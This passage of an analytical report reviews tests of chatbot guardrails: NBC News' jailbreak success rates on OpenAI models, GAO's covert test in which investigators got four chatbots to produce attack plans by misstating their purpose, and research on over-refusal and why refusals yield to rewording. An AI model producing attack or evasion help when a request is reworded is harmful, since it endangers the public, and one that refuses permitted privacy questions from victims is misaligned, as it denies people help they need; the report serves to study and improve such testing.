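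### A newsroom with a jailbreak

CCDH and Follman used only prompts that an ordinary person might write. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes how, in October 2025, reporters instead used a jailbreak that they had found to work on several OpenAI models. They entered it before questions that the models would normally refuse. NBC News withheld the jailbreak's wording because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models.

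The jailbreak worked best on OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Together they answered 243 of 250 harmful questions, or 97.2 percent, with clear instructions. It also worked on o4-mini 93 percent of the time and on GPT-5-mini 49 percent of the time, though NBC News does not give the number of attempts for either model. The questions ranged from biological and nuclear weapons to poisons and bank fraud, so these rates are not for weapons alone.

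GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, refused all 20 times. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the jailbreak worked on GPT-5 one time in seven, about 5 percent of such tests would still produce 20 straight refusals. A larger problem was that ChatGPT did not always use GPT-5. After ten messages in five hours, it switched free users to GPT-5-mini, which failed about half the time.

NBC News also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, asking about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All of them declined. The result applies only to this jailbreak, which the reporters publicized because it worked on OpenAI's models. A search that began with Claude or Grok might have found a different one.

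Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, read ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. The guardrail still failed, because OpenAI forbids the model from giving any step toward such a weapon.

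OpenAI said that asking its chatbots for help with causing mass harm breaks its usage policies, that it may ban users who do so repeatedly, and that it constantly refines its models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they use multiple layers of safeguards, and xAI did not reply. OpenAI's answer is somewhat persuasive for ChatGPT but hardly at all for the open-weight models, which failed most often, because people can run those on their own computers without an account for OpenAI to ban.

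### Which conclusions each design supports

| Test | Form | What the user revealed | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN, late 2025 | Short conversations with ten consumer chatbots | Strong hints of violence | 720 responses | Eight chatbots helped in over half |
| ADL, September 2025 | Set prompts, 17 open-weight and two closed models | Varied by prompt | Total not stated in press reports | 68 percent dangerous content on homemade firearms |
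| NBC News, October 2025 | Jailbreak followed by a harmful question | A plainly harmful request | 250 on two open-weight models, 20 on GPT-5 | 97.2 percent and 0 percent failures |
| Mother Jones, April 2026 | Voice conversations with ChatGPT | Growing hints, no stated plan | Two accounts | One held, one gave way |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | Single prompts to 27 models | Harm, no harmful purpose, or research | Almost 2,500 responses | 57 percent full refusals |

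Single prompts are better than conversations for finding out what causes a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism could change only the stated purpose and attribute the difference in replies to that change. Follman could not do that, because each of his questions depended on the last reply. But his conversation was much closer to what a troubled person might do. It also showed ChatGPT refusing to discuss a subject and then discussing it with the same user a moment later, a fault that a single prompt could not reveal.

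The tests also check different rules. CCDH's users revealed their bad intent, so its results mainly show how well chatbots recognize it. CT-AI's researcher concealed any bad intent, so a refusal depended on whether the model treated the information itself as too dangerous to give. A chatbot could do well on one test and badly on the other. Claude ranked at or near the top of both, which is better evidence for its guardrails than either result alone, although its 68 percent on CCDH's test is still far from perfect.

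Results also depend on whether testers use the consumer app or the version that developers connect to. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), in an audit of four major chatbots, treats these as distinct systems even when both run on the same model. The vendor adds the least to the developer version, and it may have fewer protections. In CCDH's tests, Snapchat's My AI, which Gizmodo describes as a wrapper around ChatGPT, refused 54 percent of requests. ChatGPT helped with 61 percent, so it can have refused no more than 39 percent. The 15-point gap hints that the surrounding product can change how often a chatbot refuses, but chance could produce a gap about that large in samples of this size. CT-AI's averages come mostly from open-weight models, so they are a poor guide to how the ChatGPT app will respond.

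Scoring is the hardest part to check from outside. Follman and his specialist read every reply, and Batalis read ten. Hadley does not say whether people or software graded CT-AI's responses in July. In October, there were about 84,000 replies if every model received every request. That is far too many for a small nonprofit to read closely, so software presumably did much of the grading. Software graders make mistakes, and a few mistakes can change the results when one complete answer is enough to fail a model. If all 627 requests concerned mass-casualty subjects, a grader that wrongly marked one harmless reply in a thousand as a complete answer could fail nearly half of a group of safe models. Publishing a sample of hand-checked replies, with the dangerous details removed, would largely settle the matter.

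These tests were all short. CCDH's scenarios ended after four prompts, and Follman's second conversation lasted about 20 minutes. The government investigators who tested four chatbots in May 2026 took longer, but still less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Someone seriously planning an attack may have weeks and can change approach after every refusal, so the failure rates from short tests with fixed prompts are probably too low for such a person.

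## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could spend hours with each chatbot and change their approach after every refusal, whereas the campaign groups used fixed prompts. GAO usually audits federal agencies, and FedScoop describes this test of commercial products as a departure. Senator Hassan requested the test as the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, which may explain why half of it concerned economic damage. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), and the tests took place in the spring. GAO dated its 61-page report October 16 and published it on November 18.

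### Four chatbots and two scenarios

MeriTalk reports that GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose the four most used chatbots as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, GAO settled on two scenarios. In one, the user wanted to build a homemade bomb that could kill many people. In the other, the user wanted to attack the electrical grid and harm the economy.

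GAO assigned two chatbots to each scenario at random. It identified each chatbot in its results only by a random letter from A to D, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell whether Gemini, for instance, helped with the bomb or with the grid.

GAO assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios at random, which answers the suspicion that it gave the easier task to a company it wanted to embarrass. But with only two chatbots per scenario, chance can't be relied on to even out the differences between the groups, as it tends to in a large medical trial. If the bomb plans turned out better than the grid plans, nobody could say whether the task or the chatbots made the difference.

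The investigators posed as ordinary users, and the companies did not know about the test. GAO ran the experiment once on each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). A single run could include many prompts, and FedScoop reports that GAO sent more than 300 to one company's chatbot.

GAO withheld the prompts and the details of its methods so that nobody could copy them. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, describing a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to publish at all. The secrecy is easy to justify, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning the test or judging how much skill it took.

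### Refusals that did not last

Every chatbot's guardrails were triggered at some point. According to GAO, the responses included refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but its investigators got around the guardrails with common techniques, such as misstating the purpose of a request. Both chatbots in the bomb scenario refused at first and later gave the information, according to Scripps News. In the grid scenario, one chatbot at first refused to explain how to obtain the materials, then explained it. Follman had seen ChatGPT refuse and then comply within a single conversation.

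Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. This is an upper limit, so the results wouldn't distinguish a chatbot that took two hours from one that took eleven. GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The figure also seems to cover only the testing, so the whole job took longer if the investigators assembled the plans separately.

All four chatbots suggested a method of attack and a specific location. Both bomb plans included an exact date and time, while one grid plan included only a season and the other included no timing. FedScoop reports that both grid plans involved drones, but GAO's summary describes one plan with a drone and one with firearms. The chatbots that planned grid attacks also produced a map and an image to illustrate their plans.

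Both chatbots in the bomb scenario also suggested ways to avoid law enforcement's attention, ABC News reports. GAO judged that at least one of them had given enough information to help a malicious person escape detection. One chatbot included the advice in a timeline for the attack, so it is unlikely to have treated the request as a question about privacy. The investigators may still have presented the attack as something lawful, such as research or fiction. If so, the chatbot's first mistake was accepting that explanation for the bomb, and its advice about the police followed from that.

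### How GAO checked the plans

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance, site visits and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad in a large metropolitan area. Walsh told Cybernews that investigators showed the commander "the recipe" and that he confirmed it would detonate. Other experts confirmed that the grid attacks would have had an effect, according to FedScoop.

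The commander's opinion is good evidence that the instructions were sound, though weaker than a physical test. IBTimes UK reports that GAO modified some verification steps for safety and did not test every instruction. GAO called the plans "largely viable" and said it had assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether an attack would succeed. The success of a real attempt would also depend on things a chatbot can't control, such as whether a shop assistant became suspicious.

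The plans contained errors. One had roads in the wrong place, and another left out high walls that would have hidden the target, Mascaro reports. One plan depended on an event that did not take place on the proposed date.

Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had "some hiccups" but that the chatbots designing explosives were completely "free of hallucinations", meaning made-up information. This seems to conflict with the wrong date, which must have been in one of the two bomb plans because only they gave exact dates. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions, which would fit with what the bomb squad commander said. Even so, the bomb would have detonated on the wrong day, so the plan was less successful than his description suggests.

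These mistakes would hinder an attacker only slightly. GAO found the wrong roads and the walls by going to look, and an attacker could do the same at some risk of being noticed. A faulty bomb design would be a much bigger obstacle for an amateur, who has no bomb squad commander to consult. He also could not have known that the instructions GAO obtained were sound.

### Late reactions from the companies

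In addition to one company's late suspension of an investigator's account, two other companies removed portions of the chat histories, according to IBTimes UK. GAO could not determine whether these removals were safety measures or faults. Scripps News reports that the removals occurred in the grid scenario and included information the chatbots had already provided.

Even if the removals were deliberate, they and the suspension came too late to keep the information from the investigators, who had already had the chance to read and copy it. But an attacker would still have to obtain materials and travel, which could take days or weeks, so a company that noticed him after the conversation could still alert the police in time. GAO's test wasn't designed to measure how often that would happen, because the investigators had no attack to prepare and so gave the companies nothing further to notice.

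### The companies' objections and GAO's answers

The report includes letters to GAO from all four developers. None rejected the central finding outright, but each offered reasons to give it less weight.

Anthropic objected that the results shouldn't be used to compare the chatbots, because GAO had run too few trials and had given the chatbots different tasks. GAO agreed. All four chatbots failed, but they could still differ greatly in how well they resist. One may have complied after the first rewording of a request and another only after several hours of careful work. Some news coverage overlooks this and treats the four as equally weak.

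Anthropic also said it could not verify the findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, but Anthropic evidently still needed more when it sent its letter in October. Withholding the full conversations from the public protects people, but GAO should be able to share them in confidence with the developer that has to fix the fault.

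OpenAI mainly objected that the report made it unclear where the details in the plans came from. GAO pointed to additional information in its methodology and said its purpose was to examine how someone could misuse commercially available AI.

ChatGPT clearly contributed something it should not have, but GAO's answer doesn't show how much of the plan an ordinary person could have put together. Suppose ChatGPT supplied nine of the plan's ten parts and an experienced investigator supplied the last. If the last part was a bus timetable, anyone could have found it. If it was the step that made the device work, the plan would overstate what a beginner could get from ChatGPT. A list of each part's source would settle the question, and it need not reveal the parts themselves.

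Walsh said that one company had sorted the 300 or so prompts it discussed with GAO into three roughly equal groups: those its chatbot answered harmlessly, those it refused, and those where it redirected the user toward something safer. Walsh was unimpressed, saying, "We got the nefarious information that we were after." FedScoop does not name the company, though the total is close to OpenAI's count of 325 responses.

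Brinsa's objection to judging replies one at a time also applies to this sorting. A list of public events is harmless by itself, but it becomes part of an attack plan when someone uses it to choose a date. So the three replies that OpenAI counted as failures are probably the ones that were unacceptable on their own.

Google objected that the tests used earlier models. Homeland Security Newswire lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All were on sale to consumers that spring, so they weren't obsolete, but at least five months passed between the tests and publication, and the companies released new models in the meantime. GAO acknowledged that providers would keep refining their safeguards but still concluded that "in its current state, this technology can potentially be dangerous", although it had tested earlier versions. Google's point is a fair warning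 that the results are dated, but any careful investigation of these products will be out of date when it is published, and the public shouldn't be expected to ignore it for that reason alone.

SpaceXAI told GAO that it moderates different kinds of accounts differently, and that the paid, US-based accounts used in the test had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. This implies that Grok might have been stricter with an anonymous free user. The policy makes some sense, because police can trace a paying customer through billing records. But GAO's reply to OpenAI about the test's purpose would also apply here, since paid accounts are commercially available to anyone with a bank card. A billing record also wouldn't deter an attacker who expects to die or doesn't think about being traced.

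### OpenAI's replay on a newer model

OpenAI reran the requests behind all 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, and told GAO that Astra generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO did not verify the result.

Astra refused all three of the prompts behind the original failures, but that is a very small sample. If OpenAI tried each prompt once, a model that failed on 63 percent of such prompts would still refuse all three about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI may have tried them many times, which would make the result much stronger. The general increase in refusals is also hard to interpret, because nearly all of the original replies were acceptable by OpenAI's own count, so some of the new refusals may be over-refusals.

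The replay was already becoming out of date when GAO published it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for Astra's successor, came out on November 17, the day before GAO's release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces extracts in which OpenAI says it adjusted when two new models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". This means a newer model had at first become easier to jailbreak. Thezvi thinks the adjustment partly fixed the problem. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had also announced on October 30 that it would further limit what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons over the following weeks. Any of these changes may have made ChatGPT safer than the version GAO tested, but a higher version number is not evidence that they did.

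### What four trials can establish

In spring 2026, GAO got attack-planning information from each of the four chatbots at least once, which is enough to show that none of them reliably withheld it from a persistent person.

GAO's success with all four chatbots is also evidence, though limited, of how often its approach would work. If the four runs were independent, the chance of four successes is the product of each chatbot's chance of giving way to investigators like GAO's. For a given average, this product is largest when the four chances are equal. If the average were 47 percent, all four attempts would therefore succeed at most about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the true average was probably higher. By the same standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a chance as low as 5 percent for any single chatbot.

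Even the average is uncertain, because the runs may not have been independent. Investigators could have used what worked on the first chatbot on the next. The estimate also applies only to the versions GAO tested and to people with its investigators' patience and resources. It can't be used as a failure rate for the general public or to rank the four companies.

A repeat of the test that could support such conclusions would put every chatbot through both scenarios several times. Ten runs of each scenario would give 20 runs per chatbot and 80 in all. At up to 12 hours a run, the testing would take up to 960 hours, or 24 working weeks for one person, which a government agency could manage. Twenty runs would usually be enough to distinguish a chatbot that complies half the time from one that complies 90 percent of the time, but too few to distinguish rates of 50 and 60 percent.

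Several testers with different levels of skill should share the runs and test the chatbots in random order, so that a tester's growing experience doesn't make the last chatbot look worse. Every run should have the same time limit, and the testers should record whether and when the chatbot first gave usable information. To address OpenAI's objection, they should label every detail in a plan as coming from the chatbot, an outside source or themselves. To address SpaceXAI's, they should use both free and paid accounts. The experts checking the plans should not know which chatbot produced them. A group with only a search engine should attempt the same tasks, to provide the comparison that Anthropic said was missing.

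GAO should separately record when each company reacted, including whether anyone reviewed the account or contacted the police. It could also leave some accounts open but inactive for a few weeks after a run to see whether a late review catches them. Once the runs were over, GAO would give the developers the full conversations in confidence but withhold a second set of prompts. When a company announced a fix, GAO could then test it with requests the company had never seen.

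GAO made no recommendations because it normally addresses them to federal agencies, and this test concerned private products. The report therefore does not require any company to undergo a second test. Hassan has said she will look into requiring more rigorous safety testing, and such legislation could make repeat tests routine.

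## Requests about avoiding surveillance, and the cost of refusing them

GAO's investigators obtained advice on avoiding the police as part of a bomb plot, and a chatbot that recognized the plot should have refused to help with any of it. Most people who want to avoid surveillance have no such plot, and the harm done by refusing depends largely on who is asking. A stalking victim, a protester, a reporter and a burglar could all type the same question, and refusing them all would stop the burglar but also deny help to the other three.

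### Who has a reason to ask

Automated license-plate readers have given many Americans a new reason to ask chatbots how to avoid surveillance. The cameras photograph passing cars and add the plate, time and place to a database that police can search. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* reports more than 100,000 readers nationwide, the vast majority from Flock Safety. Flock says its cameras make over 20 billion scans a month, according to Law360's *To Protect And Stalk*. That is about 60 for every person in the country, very few of whom are suspected of anything.

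Some of those people are hiding from a police officer. The Washington Post found at least 50 officers accused of or charged with misusing license plate cameras, often to track women they knew (Jacobs, *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras*). A Kentucky officer allegedly searched for his former girlfriend more than 2,000 times (ABC 10 News, *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex*, 2026). *Woman Changed Her Identity To Escape Abusive Cop Ex-Boyfriend* (Hughes, 2026) describes an officer who used Flock cameras to find a woman after she had taken a new identity.

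The wording of these requests is an unreliable guide to the asker's intent. A fugitive might ask "How do I keep the police from finding me?", and so might a woman whose abuser is a police officer. If she is too frightened to explain her situation, her message will look more suspicious than one from a burglar who asks politely about privacy.

Other people have reason to worry about mistakes. Engadget reports that an officer citing the town's cameras issued a Denver woman a summons for package theft. Footage from her own car helped clear her. Police also stopped several Colorado drivers after the software confused a zero with the letter O.

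Police have used Flock cameras to pursue immigrants without warrants and to track people crossing state lines for abortions, according to Mother Jones' *Police keep losing their jobs for using Flock cameras to stalk people* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Get the Flock Out'* reports that police have also used them to spy on lawful protests. Whether someone traveling for an abortion is hiding a crime may depend on which state's law applies, so even her whole story might not be enough for a chatbot to classify her request.

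In 2026 this unease turned into a political backlash. Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*. Flock replies that new city contracts have outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one this year, so its network may well still be growing. The New Republic's *They Voted to Get Rid of Flock Cameras* reports opposition in both Republican and Democratic areas. Commissioners in New Hanover County, North Carolina, voted 4–0 in September to end their contract early.

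So many people dislike the cameras that asking how to avoid them is very weak evidence of a crime. But Jacobs, in *A number of US cities are pulling the plug*, cites a former Georgia police chief who credits the system with helping to solve hundreds of cases. The suspects in those cases would have wanted the same advice on avoiding the cameras as people who simply dislike them.

### What they might be asking for

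People who ask for privacy advice want to know what others collect about them and how to limit or challenge it. Much of a good answer is legal information. For example, 27 states had statutes on license plate readers as of September 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*. The deadlines it lists for deleting routine data range from 21 days in Virginia to 180 days in Nebraska. This information would be of little use to a burglar, so a chatbot has almost no reason to withhold it.

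Requests about avoiding identification in public are harder to judge. A protester and a man planning to rob a shop may both want to pass a camera without being identified. The stated purpose matters more here than for privacy advice, because the robber could use the answer. The law may also treat pedestrians and drivers differently, and a helpful answer would need to point that out.

Disabling equipment that belongs to someone else is usually illegal. Cotton (2026) writes in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn’t Feel Like Surveillance at All* that Americans were destroying plate cameras "in droves" that August, and TechSpot reports that Florida police charged a man with three felonies for breaking a decoy. But a woman who finds a hidden tracker in her own car also needs to know how to disable it, without losing evidence or provoking the person who put it there. Even "How do I get rid of the camera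 on my street?" could come from a vandal or from a New Hanover resident preparing to address the commissioners.

Any of these requests could come from someone trying to evade the police after a crime. Under OpenAI's intent rule, the assistant should refuse if the user reveals that purpose, though it could still explain how to find a lawyer or surrender safely.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have published a test devoted to how chatbots answer people who want to avoid surveillance. The results for weapons can't substitute for one, because developers may have trained a model far more on questions about weapons than on questions about surveillance.

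Some work looks at people who want to watch someone else. A writer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) got instructions from Gemini for physically locating a person with only two questions. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) examines the risk that chatbots will help with surveillance. Neither shows how a chatbot would respond to someone trying not to be found.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers collected questions from people whose partners had used technology to monitor, harass or control them, using published interviews, Reddit and Quora. They put 193 questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. They then graded GPT-4o's answers to all 139 questions that seemed to come from victims, and the other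 three chatbots' answers to 43 of those questions.

The experts found 86 percent of the chatbots' answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. A test that only counted refusals would have missed this, because all four chatbots tried to answer every question. GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 54 percent, and Aimee the highest, at 74 percent. Answers were often unsafe because they left out a warning, for example that a sudden change to an account could alert the abuser and make him more violent.

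The other 54 questions looked as if they might have come from abusers. All four chatbots could help abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of these questions. That rate may rest on just four answers out of six, because the researchers graded by hand only six of these questions for each of those two chatbots.

The researchers had also told GPT-4o and Claude that the person asking was a victim of abuse. This was a sensible way to study advice for victims, but it gave the two models no fair chance to spot an abuser. Their answers show what an abuser could get by posing as a victim, but not whether a chatbot can tell abusers from victims when it has honest information. Newer models may also behave differently.

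The chatbots answered every question, which is mildly reassuring for victims who explain their situation, but this doesn't show how chatbots would respond to victims who don't. Bad advice and refusals both matter more because specialist help is scarce. Prakash and colleagues know of only three clinics in the United States that deal with this kind of abuse.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

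To identify chatbots that refuse everything, researchers test harmless requests alongside harmful ones that resemble them. They report the share of harmful requests that the chatbot answered and the share of harmless requests that it refused.

Röttger and colleagues introduced one of the first such tests, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that share words with unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and a set of unsafe prompts for contrast. Cui and colleagues introduced OR-Bench in 2024, with about 80,000 prompts that sound toxic but are safe. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that Cui's group later compared 32 models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and its over-refusal rate. This measure compares rankings, and would be 1 if models that were better at refusing harmful requests always refused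 more harmless ones too.

Pattison and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the trade-off is structural, but that may be too strong a conclusion. The models could differ mainly in how cautious their developers chose to make them, and a model that interprets requests more accurately could reduce both errors.

Later results suggest that this has happened with the simpler cases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, not counting jailbreak tests. The classic over-refusal sets were "close to saturated", meaning that the models made too few mistakes for those sets to distinguish between them. But the models still refused at least 753 different prompts outside the harmful group, some of which may have been borderline. The researchers retried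 each of these refused prompts four times, in 18,072 conversations in total, which gives the minimum of 753 if they retried every prompt on all six models.

Harry Potter is an easy case because no reasonable person would object to an answer. A request to avoid surveillance may involve breaking a real rule for a good reason. Pattison and colleagues tested this sort of rule-breaking by using a language model to write 1,290 requests for help evading rules. Most of the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or had a justified exception. For comparison, 209 requests concerned fair rules that a chatbot should help to uphold. In one scenario, one model helped a journalist under authoritarian censorship and another refused.

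Across 18 model configurations, the models helped users evade bad rules 24.6 percent of the time and fair rules 4.2 percent of the time, so their replies depended to some extent on whether a rule deserved respect. But Pattison and colleagues counted any reply as a refusal if the user still couldn't do what they had asked, including replies that suggested filing a complaint or consulting a lawyer. Sometimes that is the best advice, so the 75.4 percent refusal rate for bad rules probably overstates how often the models were wrong.

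More than half of the requests to evade bad rules called for knowledge that could be dangerous, often about computer or physical security. When the knowledge did not seem dangerous, the models helped evade bad rules about 40 percent of the time and fair rules about 7 percent of the time. When it did, the published averages imply that they helped with about 13 percent of requests involving bad rules and 4 percent of those involving fair ones. Many questions about surveillance involve security, so models may be especially poor at telling bad rules from fair ones in that area. This is a guess, because the main results do not separate surveillance from other subjects.

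GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8 percent of requests to evade bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent, but it also helped evade fair rules 33.5 percent of the time. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok is more permissive but no better at distinguishing bad rules from fair ones. In percentage points, though, Grok's gap between the two was 24.5, slightly wider than the average of about 20. Its ratio was worse than average, since it was less than twice as likely to help evade a bad rule as a fair one, while the average model was nearly six times as likely. Ranking the models therefore requires deciding how serious it is to refuse help with evading bad rules and how serious it is to help evade fair ones.

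The rankings can also change with the test. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, warns that results depend heavily on the benchmark, the grader, the mix of prompts and the setting in which people use the model. The audit used two software graders from different model families and examined where they disagreed.

### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to avoid surveillance, and 50 of them are hiding a crime. A classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 by how suspicious it looks, and the company sets the score at which the chatbot refuses. These invented figures show what might happen at three settings.

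| Refuse at a score of | Harmful requests refused, of 50 | Legitimate requests refused, of 950 | Failure rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 20 | 19 | 60 percent | 2 percent |
| 60 or more | 35 | 76 | 30 percent | 8 percent |
| 40 or more | 45 | 285 | 10 percent | 30 percent |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 stops 15 more harmful requests and turns away 57 more legitimate users, or about four for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it to 40 stops only 10 more and turns away another 209, or about 21 for each. The ratio rises because the filter catches the most obvious harmful requests first, and the rest are harder to tell apart from legitimate ones.

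A company might readily accept that trade-off to keep someone from growing a dangerous pathogen. It is much harder to justify for advice about cameras, especially if the burglar can find the same advice elsewhere and some of the 209 are hiding from violent partners. The figure of 10 extra harmful requests is also a generous estimate of what the filter stops, because it rests on the assumption that nobody who is refused asks again.

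The mix of users matters as much as the threshold. At the strictest setting, the chatbot refuses 330 people, and 285 of them, or 86 percent, had a legitimate reason to ask. In a test with 500 harmful and 500 legitimate requests, the same filter would refuse 450 of the harmful ones and 150 of the legitimate ones, so only a quarter of its refusals would be mistakes. A benchmark with equal numbers of each can therefore make a filter look far more accurate than it is in use. The real proportion of people without a legitimate reason to ask is unknown, at least outside the companies, but it is probably small for questions about plate cameras.

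A classifier that used the whole conversation could reduce this trade-off. It might stop 45 harmful requests while refusing only 76 legitimate ones, because some users will have mentioned a restraining order or a robbery earlier.

### A test that would show whether chatbots can tell

A useful test would start with about 180 questions, 60 each on privacy advice, avoiding identification in public and disabling equipment. Each question would appear in four versions, worded the same except for the user's explanation. In the first, the user gives no reason. In the second, the reason is plainly lawful, such as protecting a source. In the third, it is lawful but sounds suspicious, as with a woman whose abuser is a police officer. In the fourth, the user admits to hiding a crime. Asking each version three times would help separate the effect of the explanation from chance.

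Before testing begins, a panel of experts should decide which requests deserve an answer. The panel could include advocates for abuse victims, privacy lawyers and police officers from several states, working independently. The testers should report results separately for requests the experts disagree on, because a chatbot can't be marked wrong without an agreed right answer.

Graders need to do more than count refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer to a reply that refuses to help even with safe, related questions. Its second grade covers both partial compliance and refusals that offer a safe alternative, so graders should separate the two. They should also check whether each answer is accurate and safe to follow, as Prakash and colleagues did.

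Software could do most of the grading if people checked enough of its grades. In Pattison and colleagues' study, two reviewers agreed closely with the software on whether a reply helped, deflected or refused, which is the judgment that matters most for this test. They agreed with it much less on whether the reply had considered the user's reasons.

With three repeats, each chatbot would give 2,160 replies. If the repeats always matched, the testers would effectively have 180 observations for each version, and the margin of error would be at most about 7 percentage points. The margin could reach about 13 points within a single group of 60 questions, so the test could detect a large difference there but could not rank similar products. The testers should use both the consumer apps and the developer versions.

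Tests should also put some questions in longer conversations, with the user explaining the request either several messages before the question or just after the answer. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* recommends testing euphemisms and requests spread over several turns. These conversations would show whether a chatbot takes into account a robbery the user described ten minutes earlier, and whether it stops helping if the user mentions the robbery only after getting an answer.

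A chatbot that sorts these requests well would answer nearly everyone who gives a lawful reason and refuse nearly everyone who admits a crime. If it refused the officer's victim about as often as the admitted criminal, it would probably be reacting to the mention of police. If it answered people who gave a lawful reason but refused those who gave none, it would be making people explain why they want privacy, though anyone can invent an explanation. A burglar who claims to be a victim sends the same message as a victim, so the testers should not score the chatbot on whether it catches him. They could publish the results for every version and keep the questions about disabling equipment private.

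## Why refusals give way to rewording and persistence

No chatbot can tell a burglar from a stalking victim if both give the same explanation, but a better model could have avoided many of the failures that testers found. For example, ChatGPT refused to discuss a subject with Follman and then discussed it a moment later, although his hints about a shooting were still in the conversation. Researchers have several explanations for such failures, but most of their evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders cannot examine the inner workings of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

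### Training to help and training to refuse

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that later researchers still take as a starting point.

One proposed explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims agree for most messages but conflict when a harmful request also looks like an ordinary instruction. The model has no separate set of rules for choosing between them. The same internal numbers serve all three aims, so the reply depends on which aim the wording favors. Rewording a request can therefore make helping seem more appropriate without changing the information requested.

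Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the training. The method behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that GPT-4 builds on, penalized the model for moving too far from its original version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. So the training that taught the model to refuse also pushed it to keep behaving like a program that continues whatever text it receives.

The other proposed cause is mismatched generalization. A model first learns from text in many languages, styles and formats, but its refusal training uses far fewer examples. If a request is in a form that the model can interpret but the refusal examples never covered, the model may answer it as if it were harmless.

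Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the companies' safety testing. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered one of them and Claude none. But each model gave an on-topic answer to at least one of 28 altered versions of every request. On another 317 requests, trying the three most effective alterations got answers to 96 percent from GPT-4 and 99 percent from Claude. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy.

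Two results from that test explain why developers find the problem hard to patch. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained specifically against harmful role play, refused every role-play request, including a harmless one, but still failed on other kinds of rewording. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo could not interpret some of the stranger inputs, while GPT-4 could and sometimes answered them. A more capable model can interpret more kinds of request, so its refusal training has to cover more.

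Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly because they couldn't inspect the inner workings of GPT-4 and Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a hypothesis and described the reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization, finding that a model can resist several techniques one at a time but fail when they are combined.

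Developers have improved on the models of 2023. GPT-5 refused 20 times in a row in the NBC News test, which would have been surprising then. But GAO's investigators got past the guardrails of four newer chatbots by misstating their purpose. That looks more like competing objectives than an unfamiliar kind of input, though nobody outside GAO can be sure because it withheld the prompts.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

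A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. A reply that begins "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal, because most text that begins that way does. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training relies heavily on this tendency.

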